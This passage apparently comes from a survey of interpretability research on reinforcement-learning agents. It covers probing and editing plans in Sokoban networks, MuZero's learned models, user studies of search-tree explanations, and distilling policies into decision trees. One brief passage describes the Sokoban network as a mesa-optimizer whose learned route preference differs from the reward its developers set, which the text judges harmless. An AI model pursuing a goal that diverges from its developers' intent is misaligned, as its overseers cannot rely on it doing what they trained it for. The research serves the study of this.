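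In another test, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty cell blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. Plans improved these predictions too, but the hidden activity of the DRC and IMPALA did not. These networks had probably learned to ignore the blue tile because it never affected the game or the reward. A developer can train a planner's model to represent everything on the board, including things that don't affect the reward.

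Chung and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual learned model with one that predicts the actual board, and they penalised errors in the predicted board during training. This limits the 87 percent result to a planner with an unusually readable model. The predictor that reached 87 percent was also a neural network trained on thousands of examples, and a person looking at the same plan might predict less well.

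An agent without a plan can be just as predictable. Chung and colleagues also trained a model of the game alongside the DRC and IMPALA, let each agent play five moves inside it, and gave the predictor the result. The predictor was then more accurate for these two agents than for MuZero and Thinker, whose plans it was given. The model was so accurate that the agents behaved almost exactly as they did in the real game. This method works on a completely opaque network, but it doesn't explain any of the moves.

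Plans regained their advantage over simulation when Chung and colleagues made the learned models worse. They used a much smaller model, made the game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions, or displayed the player up to one cell away from its true position. Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less with plans than with simulation. Even when its model is poor, a planner can act on its plan, so the plan still shows what the agent is about to do. A network in a faulty simulation receives boards unlike any in its training and may behave differently on them. Results for the blue tile were mixed, and Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind in these harder conditions.

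### Reading a plan from the DRC's memory

Chung also took part in a closer study of the DRC. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues define planning in a way that does not require an explicit forward model. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
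3. The plans influence which actions it takes.

The DRC's better results with extra computing time don't establish any of the three, since the network could be using the time in some other way. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for plans in its memory. The memory has the same layout as the board, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every cell. They guessed that a network of this shape would plan cell by cell, and chose two concepts to look for:

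- **Agent approach direction:** whether the player will step onto this cell again and, if so, from which side the next time.
- **Box push direction:** whether the player will push a box off this cell and, if so, in which direction the next time.

In the small Sokoban level used earlier, the winning plan is left, down, right, right. The box push direction is "right" for the box's starting cell and for the cell to its right, and "never" for the other ten cells. The agent approach direction is "from the right" for the top-left cell, "from above" for the cell below it, "from the left" for the two cells the box leaves, and "never" everywhere else. Together, the two maps describe the whole solution.

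To look for these concepts, Bush and colleagues used linear probes, the simplest kind of classifier. For each possible answer *k*, such as "up" or "never", the probe calculates

*l<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *g*,

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers for one cell and *w<sub>k</sub>* is a list of 32 learned weights. The probe gives the answer with the highest total. With five possible answers, it has only 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 recorded episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the memory, and it did far worse. Probes that also received the numbers for the eight surrounding cells hardly improved on those that received one cell, so the network stores the plan for a cell at that cell.

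Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. As the network computed, some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several grew at once. Bush and colleagues describe this as resembling a parallel bidirectional search. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, but a longer one replaced it because the direct route was impossible.

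They count such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. This is their weakest evidence, because the examples were selected and a route could disappear for reasons other than a prediction of where it leads. They also made a measurement that doesn't rely on selected examples. In 1,000 episodes, they forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The arrows matched the agent's later behaviour better with each round, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

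### Editing the plan

A probe can pick up information that a network holds but never uses. To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into the memory. They added a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the numbers stored for a cell:

*g′* = *g* + *w<sub>k</sub>*.

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally takes the short one. They wrote "never" into cells on the short route and the appropriate direction into a cell at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The player had two routes in 200 levels, and a box had two routes in another 200. As a control, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained probes.

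| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, control | Box's route | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control figures for the player's route varied widely between untrained probes but were far below those for trained probes. After successful edits, the probes also showed a changed plan across the rest of the board, so the edits did more than force a single move.

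These levels were simple and handmade. At about the same time, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reported edits to a similar network while it played ordinary hard levels. A probe for box pushes predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy. Editing the network's memory through this probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped a box against a wall. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82.5 percent.

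Their probe for the player's own movements shows why editing is necessary. It read the memory fairly well, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms), but edits made through it had the intended effect only 7.1 percent of the time. Without the editing test, both probes would have seemed good evidence of what drives the agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it pushes a box, which looks like indecision. During these circles, the plan in the memory changed 60 percent faster than at other times. When the researchers trained an agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it stood still for more of its time in cycles, but the total time in cycles stayed the same. They concluded that the agent walks in circles to gain computing time before a push that it cannot undo. Neither the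 network's output nor its planned route shows this reason.

### How a route grows and shrinks

Probes can show where a plan is but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same network. Its memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per cell of the board. They inspected every channel by hand and found that many could be read without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number in a cell means the player will push a box in that cell to the right.

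| What the channel holds | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the player in one direction | 10 |
| Future movement in several directions | 29 |
| The player's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three rows make up the 59 "path" channels. To test their importance, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored at the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current screen. The channels could then respond to the current board but could not carry a plan from one move to the next. The share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5 percent. Because the path group is larger, they also erased a random 37 of its channels, which lowered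 the share by 41.3 percent. Most of the plan is therefore in the path channels, but the remaining channels matter too.

Direct edits to the channels also worked better than edits through probes. Changing the channels for the player's movements had the intended effect 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the equivalent probe, counted in the same generous way. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

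By following the weights that connect the channels, they worked out how the network builds a route:

1. **Starting:** Filters that process the screen raise the numbers next to important objects. A box-right channel, for example, becomes active at a box and just to the left of a target.
2. **Extending:** Other filters copy this activity to the next cell, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Separate, weaker filters pass it to a channel for a different direction, which produces a turn. Routes therefore tend to run straight until something is in the way.
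3. **Stopping:** Targets and obstacles add negative numbers to the path channels, which cancel any activity that would spill past them.
4. **Pruning:** If a route runs into a wall, the negative number there spreads back along the route through the same filters that extended it. The route weakens as far back as the last fork, and an alternative can grow from there.
5. **Choosing:** When two directions compete in one cell, each channel suppresses the other. The stronger one soon silences the weaker.

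Each filter covers a three-by-three block of cells, so it can extend a route by only one cell in each direction. The network has nine layers of calculation per move, so routes can grow by several cells before the player acts.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the pruning in a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reached a fork, went straight on, turned at one wall and ended at another. The negative number at that second wall spread back towards the fork, weakening the route. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box. When they changed the negative number to a positive one, the network kept the dead-end route and planned to push the box through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, this change prevented pruning 85.1 percent of the time in the channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead. It did so 48.9 percent of the time in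 the channels that store nearer moves, where competition between directions also removes routes.

The network usually pushes a box along the shortest route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. Its path channels do not keep track of length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 cells long and the other 7, each two cells short of the target. The network chose the longer one. Without knowing the mechanism, an observer would naturally say that the network chooses a route because it is shorter.

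In training, the agent lost a tenth of a point for every step, so the preference the network learned differs slightly from the one its developers rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference harmless in this case. They present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

They also used the mechanism to fix a failure on larger boards. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones the activity in a long route faded before the route's ends could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve one type of level at sizes up to 40 by 40. Larger factors could make the plan chaotic.

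In 2024, the group reported with low confidence that the network does not search, because they found no sign that it compared several complete plans by their value. Their later account is closer to a search, in that routes compete, obstacles weaken them, and a route's strength acts somewhat like an estimate of its value. Taufeeque and colleagues still call the algorithm "planning-like" because these strengths don't correspond to the agent's expected reward.

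### What MuZero's learned model contains

The DRC has no explicit forward model, yet people can read much of its plan. MuZero searches with an explicit model whose hidden states need not resemble the game, and several studies have examined what those states contain.

An early study, *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) by de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, used Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The hidden state consisted of only four numbers, so the researchers could plot it. MuZero had recovered much of the real arrangement of positions and speeds, but had warped it so that states of similar value lay close together. The researchers then compared hidden states encoded from real observations with hidden states the model predicted for the same moments from the starting position. The predicted states lay in a different region from the encoded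 ones. A tool that can translate the hidden states of real positions may therefore fail on the predicted ones that the search uses.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate the model is. They trained 80 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander and Breakout. For a sequence of *h* actions, they compared the discounted reward that the game really gives, *v*, with the reward that the model predicts, *v̂*:

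error = |*v* − *v̂*|.

The error was close to zero for very short sequences and grew with length, even for the agent's usual behaviour. It was also larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. MuZero's policy network normally steers the search towards familiar moves, where the model is more reliable. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and estimated the value of positions by random play inside the model, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

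The model's predictions are least accurate for moves that the agent would seldom make. This weakens contrastive explanations, in which a person forces a different move and compares the results, because the person usually asks about such a move.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder network alongside MuZero to turn its hidden states back into pictures of the game. They tested it on Go on a small board, Gomoku (a game in which the player who gets five stones in a row wins) and three Atari games. The decoded board positions were accurate for a few moves ahead and blurred by about 20 moves ahead. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. In all three Atari games, errors grew sharply when the model looked more than five steps ahead, the furthest it looks in training.

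The search tree for one Gomoku position contained illegal moves. In some branches, a player placed a stone on an occupied point, and in others, the game continued after someone had won. The decoded boards for these states were blurry. The value estimates, however, remained accurate for up to ten moves after the end of a game.

Guei and colleagues explain how MuZero can play well with such a model. The search judges a move by the average of many value estimates, and each estimate is the true value μ plus an error δ:

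average = μ + (δ<sub>1</sub> + … + δ<sub>n</sub>) / *n*.

When estimates are averaged, those that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive states were much more accurate than single estimates. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. Cancellation did not stop agents from playing worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man once the search grew to thousands of simulations.

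The line of play that a person reads from MuZero's search may be wrong in its details, or even impossible, when the choice of move is sound. A reader who finds an illegal position in the tree could therefore wrongly conclude that the move was a mistake. A reader could also trust a bad move because its line looks sensible, although the line's high value may come from estimates in other branches.

The pictures also need careful interpretation. Training the decoder together with MuZero could change the model, although the agents played about as well with the decoder as without it. The decoder can also produce a poor picture when the hidden state contains the right information. In Breakout, it could not draw the ball even when the hidden state came from the real screen, yet the agent scored 359 points on average. The agent could hardly have done this without some information about the ball, so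 the decoder presumably failed to extract that information.

### Beyond one puzzle and one design

The most detailed results come from one small grid game, Sokoban, and one network design, the DRC. Both suit this research unusually well, because what happens in a Sokoban cell depends mostly on its neighbours and the DRC's memory has a place for every cell. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network with a different design that lacks such a memory. They say it remains an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and filters in four more networks they trained from different random starting points, but all four were DRCs. None of these studies examined a deep Q-network that plays Atari games.

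*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the editing method to self-driving cars, changing driving models' internal predictions about nearby vehicles in 100 test scenes per model. The models often changed their planned route in response, and correcting a wrong prediction often led to a better plan. The effect depended on how the model had learned to drive. One model responded reliably to edits that called for changing route or slowing down, but had difficulty with edits that called for speeding up.

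Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts because the structure of Sokoban suggested them, and useful concepts would be harder to guess in a game with hidden information or many moving enemies. Reading the channels directly doesn't require probes, but people still have to recognise a pattern, and Taufeeque and colleagues could find none in 21 of the 96 channels. They also list behaviour that their account doesn't explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then returns to the first, and they don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the player by one cell can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

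All this took a great deal of work, though the network, with 1.29 million weights, is small by current standards. AI systems may be able to take over some of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans and how these plans guide behaviour. The agents had no access to the internet or to Bush and colleagues' results, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 findings.

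On average, the group recovered 75.8 percent of the findings, while two other research systems built on the same language models recovered between 6 and 19 percent. The published paper may have been in the models' training data, but the other systems' low scores suggest that recall alone does not explain the result. The group did best at finding information with probes and less well at editing the network's memory and describing how plans form. It did not find that the network searches from both ends. One of the original paper's researchers rated 24 further ideas from the agents. Three quarters received a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they dealt with details that would reveal little about how the network plans.

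## Studies of people who read agents' explanations

In the experiment by Chung and colleagues, MuZero's plans helped a neural network predict the agent's actions. People may get less from the same plans because they read slowly and lose concentration. Most of the evidence on how people read search trees comes from a group at Oregon State University, which built a strategy game and a planning agent, then asked several kinds of people to find the agent's mistakes.

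### A search two waves deep

The game, Tug of War, runs on the engine of the commercial strategy game StarCraft 2. The map has a top and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, a new wave of soldiers marches down the lanes and attacks whatever it meets. The players don't steer the soldiers and only decide, before each wave, which buildings to buy and in which lane. Each building produces one soldier per wave. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

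Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe an agent with two neural networks: a deep Q-network that estimates the chance of winning after a purchase, and a forward model that predicts the state of the game one wave later. Before each wave, the agent takes the 20 purchases that the Q-network ranks highest and pairs each with 10 likely enemy purchases, which gives 200 predicted states. From each state, it considers 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the enemy's, which gives 200 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 end points. The Q-network estimates the chance of winning at each end point. The agent then makes the purchase with the best result, assuming that the enemy will always choose the reply that is worst for the agent.

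The record of one decision therefore holds up to 3,200 predicted states. Reading them all at five seconds each would take almost four and a half hours, and a game can have 40 decisions. But each state is easy to understand, unlike the hidden states in MuZero's search, because it lists the buildings, the health of the bases, and the number of soldiers of each type in each section of a lane.

### Four hours with 13 lost games

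Five people searched these trees for mistakes, working together for about four hours over several sessions. Three were the main developers of the software and two had designed the agent. Their interface first showed only the line of play the agent considered best, and they could click to open others.

The team collected 13 games that the agent had lost, expecting that bad reasoning had contributed to the defeats. Studying early decisions was unproductive because nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. The team concentrated instead on decisions just before that chance suddenly dropped and those where it varied sharply between purchases. They found several kinds of mistake.

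| What should hold | What the agent predicted |
|---|---|
| Damage to a base is permanent | A badly damaged base would have more health one wave later |
| Only buildings produce soldiers | The enemy would have two immortals but no building that makes them |
| A purchase in one lane leaves the other unchanged | Two purchases in the top lane would lead to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane |
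| The game ends when a base falls | The game would continue after the agent's base fell, with some chance of winning |
| Similar positions have similar prospects | Of two nearly identical futures, one would bring victory in the top lane and the other in the bottom lane |

Once the team could state a mistake as a rule, they wrote a script to look for more cases. It searched every tree from six lost games for bases that regained health. In four of the six games, the agent had predicted such a recovery at the decision just before it lost. Some of the predicted gains exceeded 10 percent.

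Such mistakes are hard to see in a reactive network. Suppose a deep Q-network played Tug of War without search and overrated a purchase because its training had included few badly damaged bases. The only visible sign would be a somewhat inflated value estimate, and the game's rules don't determine what that estimate should be. They do govern quantities in a predicted state, such as a base's health. Lam and colleagues add that saliency maps and similar explanations let people judge only whole decisions, for example that a move was obviously bad or that the network responded to something irrelevant. People can rarely make such judgements about a strong agent in a complicated game.

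The tree helps less with the last mistake in the table, which comes from the Q-network's estimates. The team noticed this mistake because the tree showed two similar positions side by side, but a researcher could make the same comparison with a reactive network by giving it both positions.

The case study shows that a search tree can expose real faults to people who know the agent very well. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same five people would have found as much by watching the games or studying a reactive version. The five also had no list of the agent's faults, so they could not tell how many they had missed. Lam and colleagues compare searching such trees without guidance to looking for a needle in a haystack.

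### Rules that search the tree

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) turned the script into a general tool that stores the agent's search trees in a database and lets a person write rules that the predictions should never break. The agent's developers tried it on one lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted steps from one state to the next. The enemy's top base gained health in 26,540 of these steps, about a quarter.

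This agent still won 80 to 90 percent of its games against agents that did not plan. An impossible prediction in the tree is therefore weak evidence that the move was bad, as with MuZero's illegal board positions. Neither study corrected the predictions to see whether the agent then played better.

Seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the game also used the tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, they had about an hour and a half to write rules. They wrote 126, of which 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described situations that should usually hold, and 16 were wrong. About two thirds of the valid ones were not variations on the examples the students had received. One student's rule was that the agent should have no chance of winning in the top lane once its top base is destroyed, and the agent broke it.

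Writing rules spares people from reading thousands of states, but it requires a search tree whose contents have names, so the tool would not work on MuZero. This study had no comparison group either. It measured how many rules people wrote and how good they were, but not what share of the agent's faults the rules caught.

### The same agent with and without its tree

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (2021), by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, reports the most direct test of what a search tree adds for a reader. They randomly divided 22 people who knew strategy games but had taken no AI classes into two groups. One group could explore the agent's search tree, while the other saw only its possible purchases and the estimated chance of winning for each, which is all a reactive agent could offer. Both groups watched the same agent make the same moves, so any difference between them came from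 the explanation.

For each of seven decisions, the participants watched the game, studied the explanation for two minutes and wrote down what had happened, why, and what they would change. The researchers then counted the remarks that drew on the explanation.

| Type of remark | Purchases and values only | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about the agent | 9 | 16 |
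| Report of a fault or of a confusing explanation | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Without the tree, all four fault reports were disagreements with strategy, such as a complaint that the agent had not spent all its money. With the tree, people could also check individual predictions against the next wave. One participant wrote that only two immortals had appeared and that the prediction about marines had been wrong. These are small counts from a qualitative study, and they do not show how many of the reported faults were real.

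The median frustration rating was 9 in the group with the tree and 3 in the other group, but the group with the tree rated the task as less mentally demanding (11 against 14.5). Only 15 people answered these questions. Of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived, 10 only moved the explanation around and zoomed, so they saw only the part that the software displayed at first.

People can also see more in a readable tree than it contains. In an earlier study with 11 students, which Dodge and colleagues report in the same paper, some participants felt certain that the agent had long intended to destroy a particular base. But the agent looked only two waves ahead, and the tree showed no plan beyond that.

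### Ten known faults

To measure which faults readers miss, researchers need to know which faults are there. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, used scripts to find ten faults in the predictions of the same type of agent. Five were wrong predictions of the next state, and five were wrong estimates of who would win. They exaggerated the faults that pilot participants could hardly see.

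The researchers then gave the explanation to 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. The explanation showed 5 of the 20 purchases the agent had considered, along with the states predicted to follow. The participants examined two decisions and could spend up to 40 minutes on each.

Half of the participants worked through the tree however they liked. The other half followed a review procedure adapted from the US Army's post-exercise debriefings. They had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, and to finish one row of the tree before starting another. They could also label the problems they found.

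| Average per person | Tree alone | Tree with review procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 12% | 18% |

People who had only the tree found on average less than one fault in ten, although the tree showed every fault. They found 9 percent of the impossible states and 8 percent of the wrong estimates, so even people who know the rules of the game can miss a fault that breaks one. The procedure helped with both types. Part of its effect may be due to time, because the people who followed it spent significantly longer on both decisions.

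Several features of the experiment lowered these figures. Khanna and colleagues did not tell participants what counted as a fault, and they think the two-hour sessions were too short. But they also made the task easier by choosing the decisions, removing most of the tree and telling everyone that the agent would lose. The experiment measures how well people use a tree, but not how much the tree helped them, because nobody worked without one.

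### Explanations of reactive agents

Researchers have run larger controlled studies with reactive agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues gave 124 people without AI training a simple game in which a trained network chooses one of four objects to attack. The network splits its action value into six parts, one for each type of reward *c*, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

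*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *Q<sub>c</sub>*(*s*, *a*).

One group saw these parts as bars, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the agent's moves and score. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

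People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. The bars had a significant effect when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who did not (p = 0.012), but the effect of the saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The bars also helped people find a fault in a reactive agent. The network predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Breaking a value into meaningful parts can therefore expose some errors without any search.

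The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent. Accuracy depended mostly on which decision they were predicting. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, all four groups did worse than random guessing. On three other decisions, people who had seen both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people in the control group could use simpler reasoning that happened to work, such as assuming the agent would attack the enemy object with the lowest health. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

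Scoring predictions as right or wrong can hide differences in understanding. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), 86 people predicted an agent's next move on a board of 36 squares, where a random guess is right less than 3 percent of the time. A person who picks the agent's second choice has understood more than one who picks its last, but both are scored as wrong. Koujalgi and colleagues propose partial credit based on how the agent values or ranks the chosen move. This makes forward simulation more informative in games with many possible moves, though it assumes that the agent can supply a value for each one.

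Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested a different aid, a short video of an agent's play. They trained three deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, one with the normal rewards, one with rewards only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They then showed 133 people, recruited online, five short scenes of each agent. Two of the four groups saw randomly chosen scenes. The other two saw scenes chosen by a program, which picked those where the agent's estimated value for its best action was far above that for its second-best, and avoided scenes that looked alike. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps laid over the video.

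Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, losing points for wrong ones, and described its strategy. They then chose the better player in each pair of agents.

| What people saw | Better agent chosen | Score for objects | Satisfaction when judging strategies (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random scenes with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
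| Selected scenes | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Selected scenes with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

People who watched random scenes of two agents picked the better one about as often as they would have by guessing. Selecting the scenes significantly improved scores on both of the study's tasks when there were no saliency maps. Adding the maps made no significant difference to either score, and most participants who saw them did not mention them when justifying their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because the maps highlighted many areas, when the agent had not yet learned what was important.

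The selected scenes were the most useful aid in the study, although they gave no reasons for any move. A person needs well-chosen examples of each agent's play to judge which of two agents plays better. This aid works for any agent that assigns values to its actions, whether or not it plans.

### Reading the policy itself

The user study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave people the policy itself, whereas the studies so far gave them explanations or examples of an agent's play. Fifteen people received three controllers for balancing a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network. The researchers limited the network's weights to two values so that people could do the arithmetic. For each controller, participants worked out what it would do in five situations and then rated how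 interpretable and usable it was.

Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. When the researchers later showed them the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up. The published results give ratings and times but not the share of moves that participants worked out correctly. They support the view that people find a small tree easier to work through, as simulatability requires, but they don't show that people understand the controller better. The task was also far simpler than a video game.

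### Satisfaction and understanding

In these studies, people's ratings of explanations do not always match their performance. In *State2Explanation* (2023), 75 novices played Connect 4 and 105 played Lunar Lander after receiving different kinds of help, in groups of 15. All the groups that received explanations agreed that these had improved their understanding, but the groups' task scores differed significantly.

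Two experiments studied agents that teach people a task rather than play a game. Some participants received "placebic" explanations, which sound relevant but contain no useful information. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about as satisfied with these as with explanations they could act on. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that satisfaction was only weakly related to test results, and that the useful explanations improved those results. Both papers conclude that surveys alone are not enough to evaluate an explanation.

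Satisfaction and performance can also rise together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to explain why an agent was having trouble by assembling the reason from lists of objects and verbs. One group of 37 received explanations generated with a world model (a learned forward model), and a group of 33 received none.

| Cause of the trouble | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
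|---|---|---|
| Someone removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Someone moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Something obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |

The group with explanations was also significantly more satisfied. The study is the clearest evidence here that explanations based on predicted consequences can help people diagnose a fault. Because the other group received no explanation, the study does not show that a world model does better than other sources of explanation, such as bar charts that break down a network's action values.

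*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how well participants predicted an agent's actions separately from how they rated the explanations. A semifactual explanation states that the agent would have made the same choice even if the situation had been different in some way. Participants studied nine examples, predicted the agent's next action in new situations without seeing explanations, and then rated the explanations. Those who had seen semifactuals from an existing method predicted 68.6 percent of the actions correctly. None of the three groups saw the agent's choices without explanations, so that figure includes whatever participants learned from the choices alone.

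Recent work on explaining tree search has mostly measured users' preferences or has not yet involved users. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains route plans for transport services by translating a user's requirements into logical formulas. The 82 people surveyed significantly preferred these explanations to the alternatives, but this does not show that the explanations help people spot bad routes more often.

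*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a system in which a language model uses the recorded search to answer people's questions, such as why the agent made a move or what would have happened if it had made a different one. This could spare readers from searching the tree themselves, which Khanna and colleagues' participants did poorly even after the researchers had removed most of it. The paper leaves tests with users in realistic settings to future work. Satisfaction ratings would be a poor measure in those tests, because people may like a fluent answer that contains nothing they can use.

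## Agents built to be readable, and what that costs

Researchers can build an agent whose policy people can read, instead of explaining an opaque one, and compare its score with a network's on the same game. Small decision trees are an obvious choice, since participants in the 2019 study of pole-balancing controllers worked through a tree faster than through a small network. Reinforcement learning does not easily produce trees, because it improves a policy in many tiny steps, and the choice of which test a tree applies at each branch cannot change gradually. Most researchers therefore train a network first and then fit a tree to its play.

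### From a network to a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used method for this conversion. The trained network acts as a teacher. The tree receives a short list of numbers, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong, instead of the screen. The program repeats three steps for a fixed number of rounds:

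1. In the first round, the network plays a batch of games. In each later round, the latest tree plays them. The program stores every state that occurs, along with the move the network would make there.
2. From all the stored states, the program draws a new sample in which states with a high weight appear more often.
3. A standard algorithm grows a tree from the sample. At each branching point, it picks the test (for example, whether the ball is above the paddle) that best separates states with different moves.

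The program then keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The tree has to play the game itself because its mistakes lead to positions the network never reaches, a problem Guo and colleagues also met when they copied tree search. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that policies trained only on the teacher's own games score lower.

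The weight of a state is the difference between the network's value for the state and its value for the worst action there:

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

At the start of the Sokoban level used earlier, the best move is worth 0.970 and pushing the box down is worth 0, so the weight is 0.970. After the step left, no move can spoil the level. The worst choice, stepping back, lowers the value from 0.980 to 0.961, so the weight is about 0.02. If both positions occurred equally often in play, the sample would contain the first about 50 times as often as the second. A small tree cannot copy everything, so the weights make it use its few tests on the positions where a wrong move loses the most value.

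Counting how often a policy matches its teacher's moves would be a poor measure of how well it plays. Bastani and colleagues construct a game in which the policy "always go left" agrees with the teacher in nearly all the states it visits but earns no reward, while "always go right" disagrees much more often and earns almost the maximum.

VIPER produced trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that played Pong perfectly from the list of positions. Without weighted training examples, the same procedure needed trees about ten times as large. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not reach the best possible balance of size and score.

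Using a decision tree also makes some proofs practical. Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that their tree never misses the ball in a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The field is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. Each leaf of the tree prescribes one fixed action, so simple linear equations describe how the ball and paddle move in each region of positions. A solver found a starting position from which the paddle misses the ball, but the proof succeeded with a slightly longer paddle. The researchers could not repeat the proof for Atari Pong because they had no equations for its movement.

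### Trees that explain and trees that play

A decision tree distilled from a network can either replace the network as the player or only explain how the network plays. A tree that replaces the network needs to score well, and its rules are the actual reasons for its moves, even if it plays very differently from the network. A tree used only as an explanation has to match the network's behavior, and its own score matters much less.

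The usual measure of the match is fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action:

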